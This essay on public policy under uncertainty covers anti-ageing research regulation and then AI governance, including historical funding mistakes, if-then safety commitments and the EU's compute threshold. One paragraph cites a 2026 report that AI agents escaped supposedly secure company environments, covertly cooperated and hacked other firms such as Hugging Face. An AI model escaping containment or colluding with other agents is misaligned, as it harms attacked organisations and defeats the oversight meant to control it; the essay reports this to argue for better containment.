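European governments fund both laboratory research and help for older people. The Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing in Cologne, which is funded largely by German taxpayers, ran the experiment that combined rapamycin with trametinib in mice. Britain set aside £98 million for a "healthy ageing" programme, mainly for products and services that help people stay active and independent. The British programme is a sensible use of public money, but it does not test whether anyone can slow ageing.

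Moving from mice to people is harder, partly because drug regulators do not treat ageing as a disease. Companies normally seek approval to treat or prevent a particular condition, and insurers decide what to pay for in a similar way. A drug that slightly delayed many diseases might therefore have no obvious way to reach the market.

Researchers led by the physician Nir Barzilai proposed a way round this with a trial called TAME, for Targeting Aging with Metformin. They planned to give about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 either metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, or a placebo for six years and see whether the drug delayed a group of outcomes that included heart disease, cancer, dementia and death. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration discussed the plan with the researchers in 2015 and did not reject it. Funding was a bigger obstacle than the definition of disease, and ten years later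 the researchers were still trying to raise the money. Metformin is no longer under patent, so no company stands to earn much from a positive result.

Regulators can also judge directly whether a drug lengthens life. In 2023 the same agency agreed that the company Loyal had shown a reasonable expectation that one of its drugs would lengthen the lives of large dogs. Dogs die much sooner than people, so it is practical for a company to wait for the result.

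Classifying ageing as a disease has drawbacks. The World Health Organization planned to include "old age" in its latest international list of diseases and health problems, but withdrew the term after critics objected that doctors might use it as a reason not to look for treatable illnesses. The classification could attract investment, but it would not make any treatment work. It would be better for regulators to specify in advance which combination of delayed diseases would justify approving a treatment.

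Supporters of life extension campaigned for a 2025 Montana law that lets licensed clinics sell experimental drugs after only the first stage of human testing, which usually involves a few dozen people and mainly looks for side effects. The law is premature because patients pay for treatments that nobody has shown to work, and those who can buy a drug have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

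### Planning for AI in 2026

Governments have made the mistakes of both cutting AI research too deeply and spending too much on it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for a British research council and found that it had fallen far short of what researchers had promised. He was largely right about the results up to then, but Britain then cut its support so sharply that few universities could continue the work. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that would reason by logic. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars on an approach that the rest of the industry soon abandoned.

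Officials now face AI that already works in many ways but whose limits remain in dispute. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel warned in its preliminary report that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also led the International AI Safety Report, so the similar warnings in the two reports are not entirely independent. In September he urged governments to act at once (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

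Bengio could cite *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), which reports that AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. One of the targets, in July, was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. These incidents are strong evidence that companies cannot yet contain their systems reliably. They do not show how capable AI will become, but a government can require better containment without knowing that.

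One way to plan under such doubt is to decide in advance how to respond to a particular test result. A statement carried by the news agency AAP when the safety report came out recommends tests of AI models, thresholds for dangerous abilities and "if-then" safety commitments. For example, a company might promise that if a model can substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has added specified protections. Despite the similar name, this avoids the mistake that Nordmann described, because the commitment takes effect only if someone checks the model and finds that it meets the condition.

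The method depends on good tests, because testers might miss a model's dangerous ability. According to the statement that AAP carried, methods for managing AI risks are immature and have few numerical standards. Companies also have an incentive to set thresholds that their next model will not reach.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, relies partly on a cruder measure, the amount of computing used in training. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Officials can apply this rule before anyone knows what the model can do, which helps with the evidence dilemma. But the measure may become outdated. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, after five years developers could match a model at the threshold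 with about a thirtieth of the calculations and avoid the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold, and companies can argue that a particular model is not dangerous, so officials can correct a bad guess, as Collingridge advised.

In these cases doubt about AI's limits has led to testing, but the public cannot always judge the tests. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of the most advanced models, but Hiscott and colleagues report that it decided not to publish the framework. Secrecy may make it harder for developers to train models to pass the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing which results would lead the government to act.
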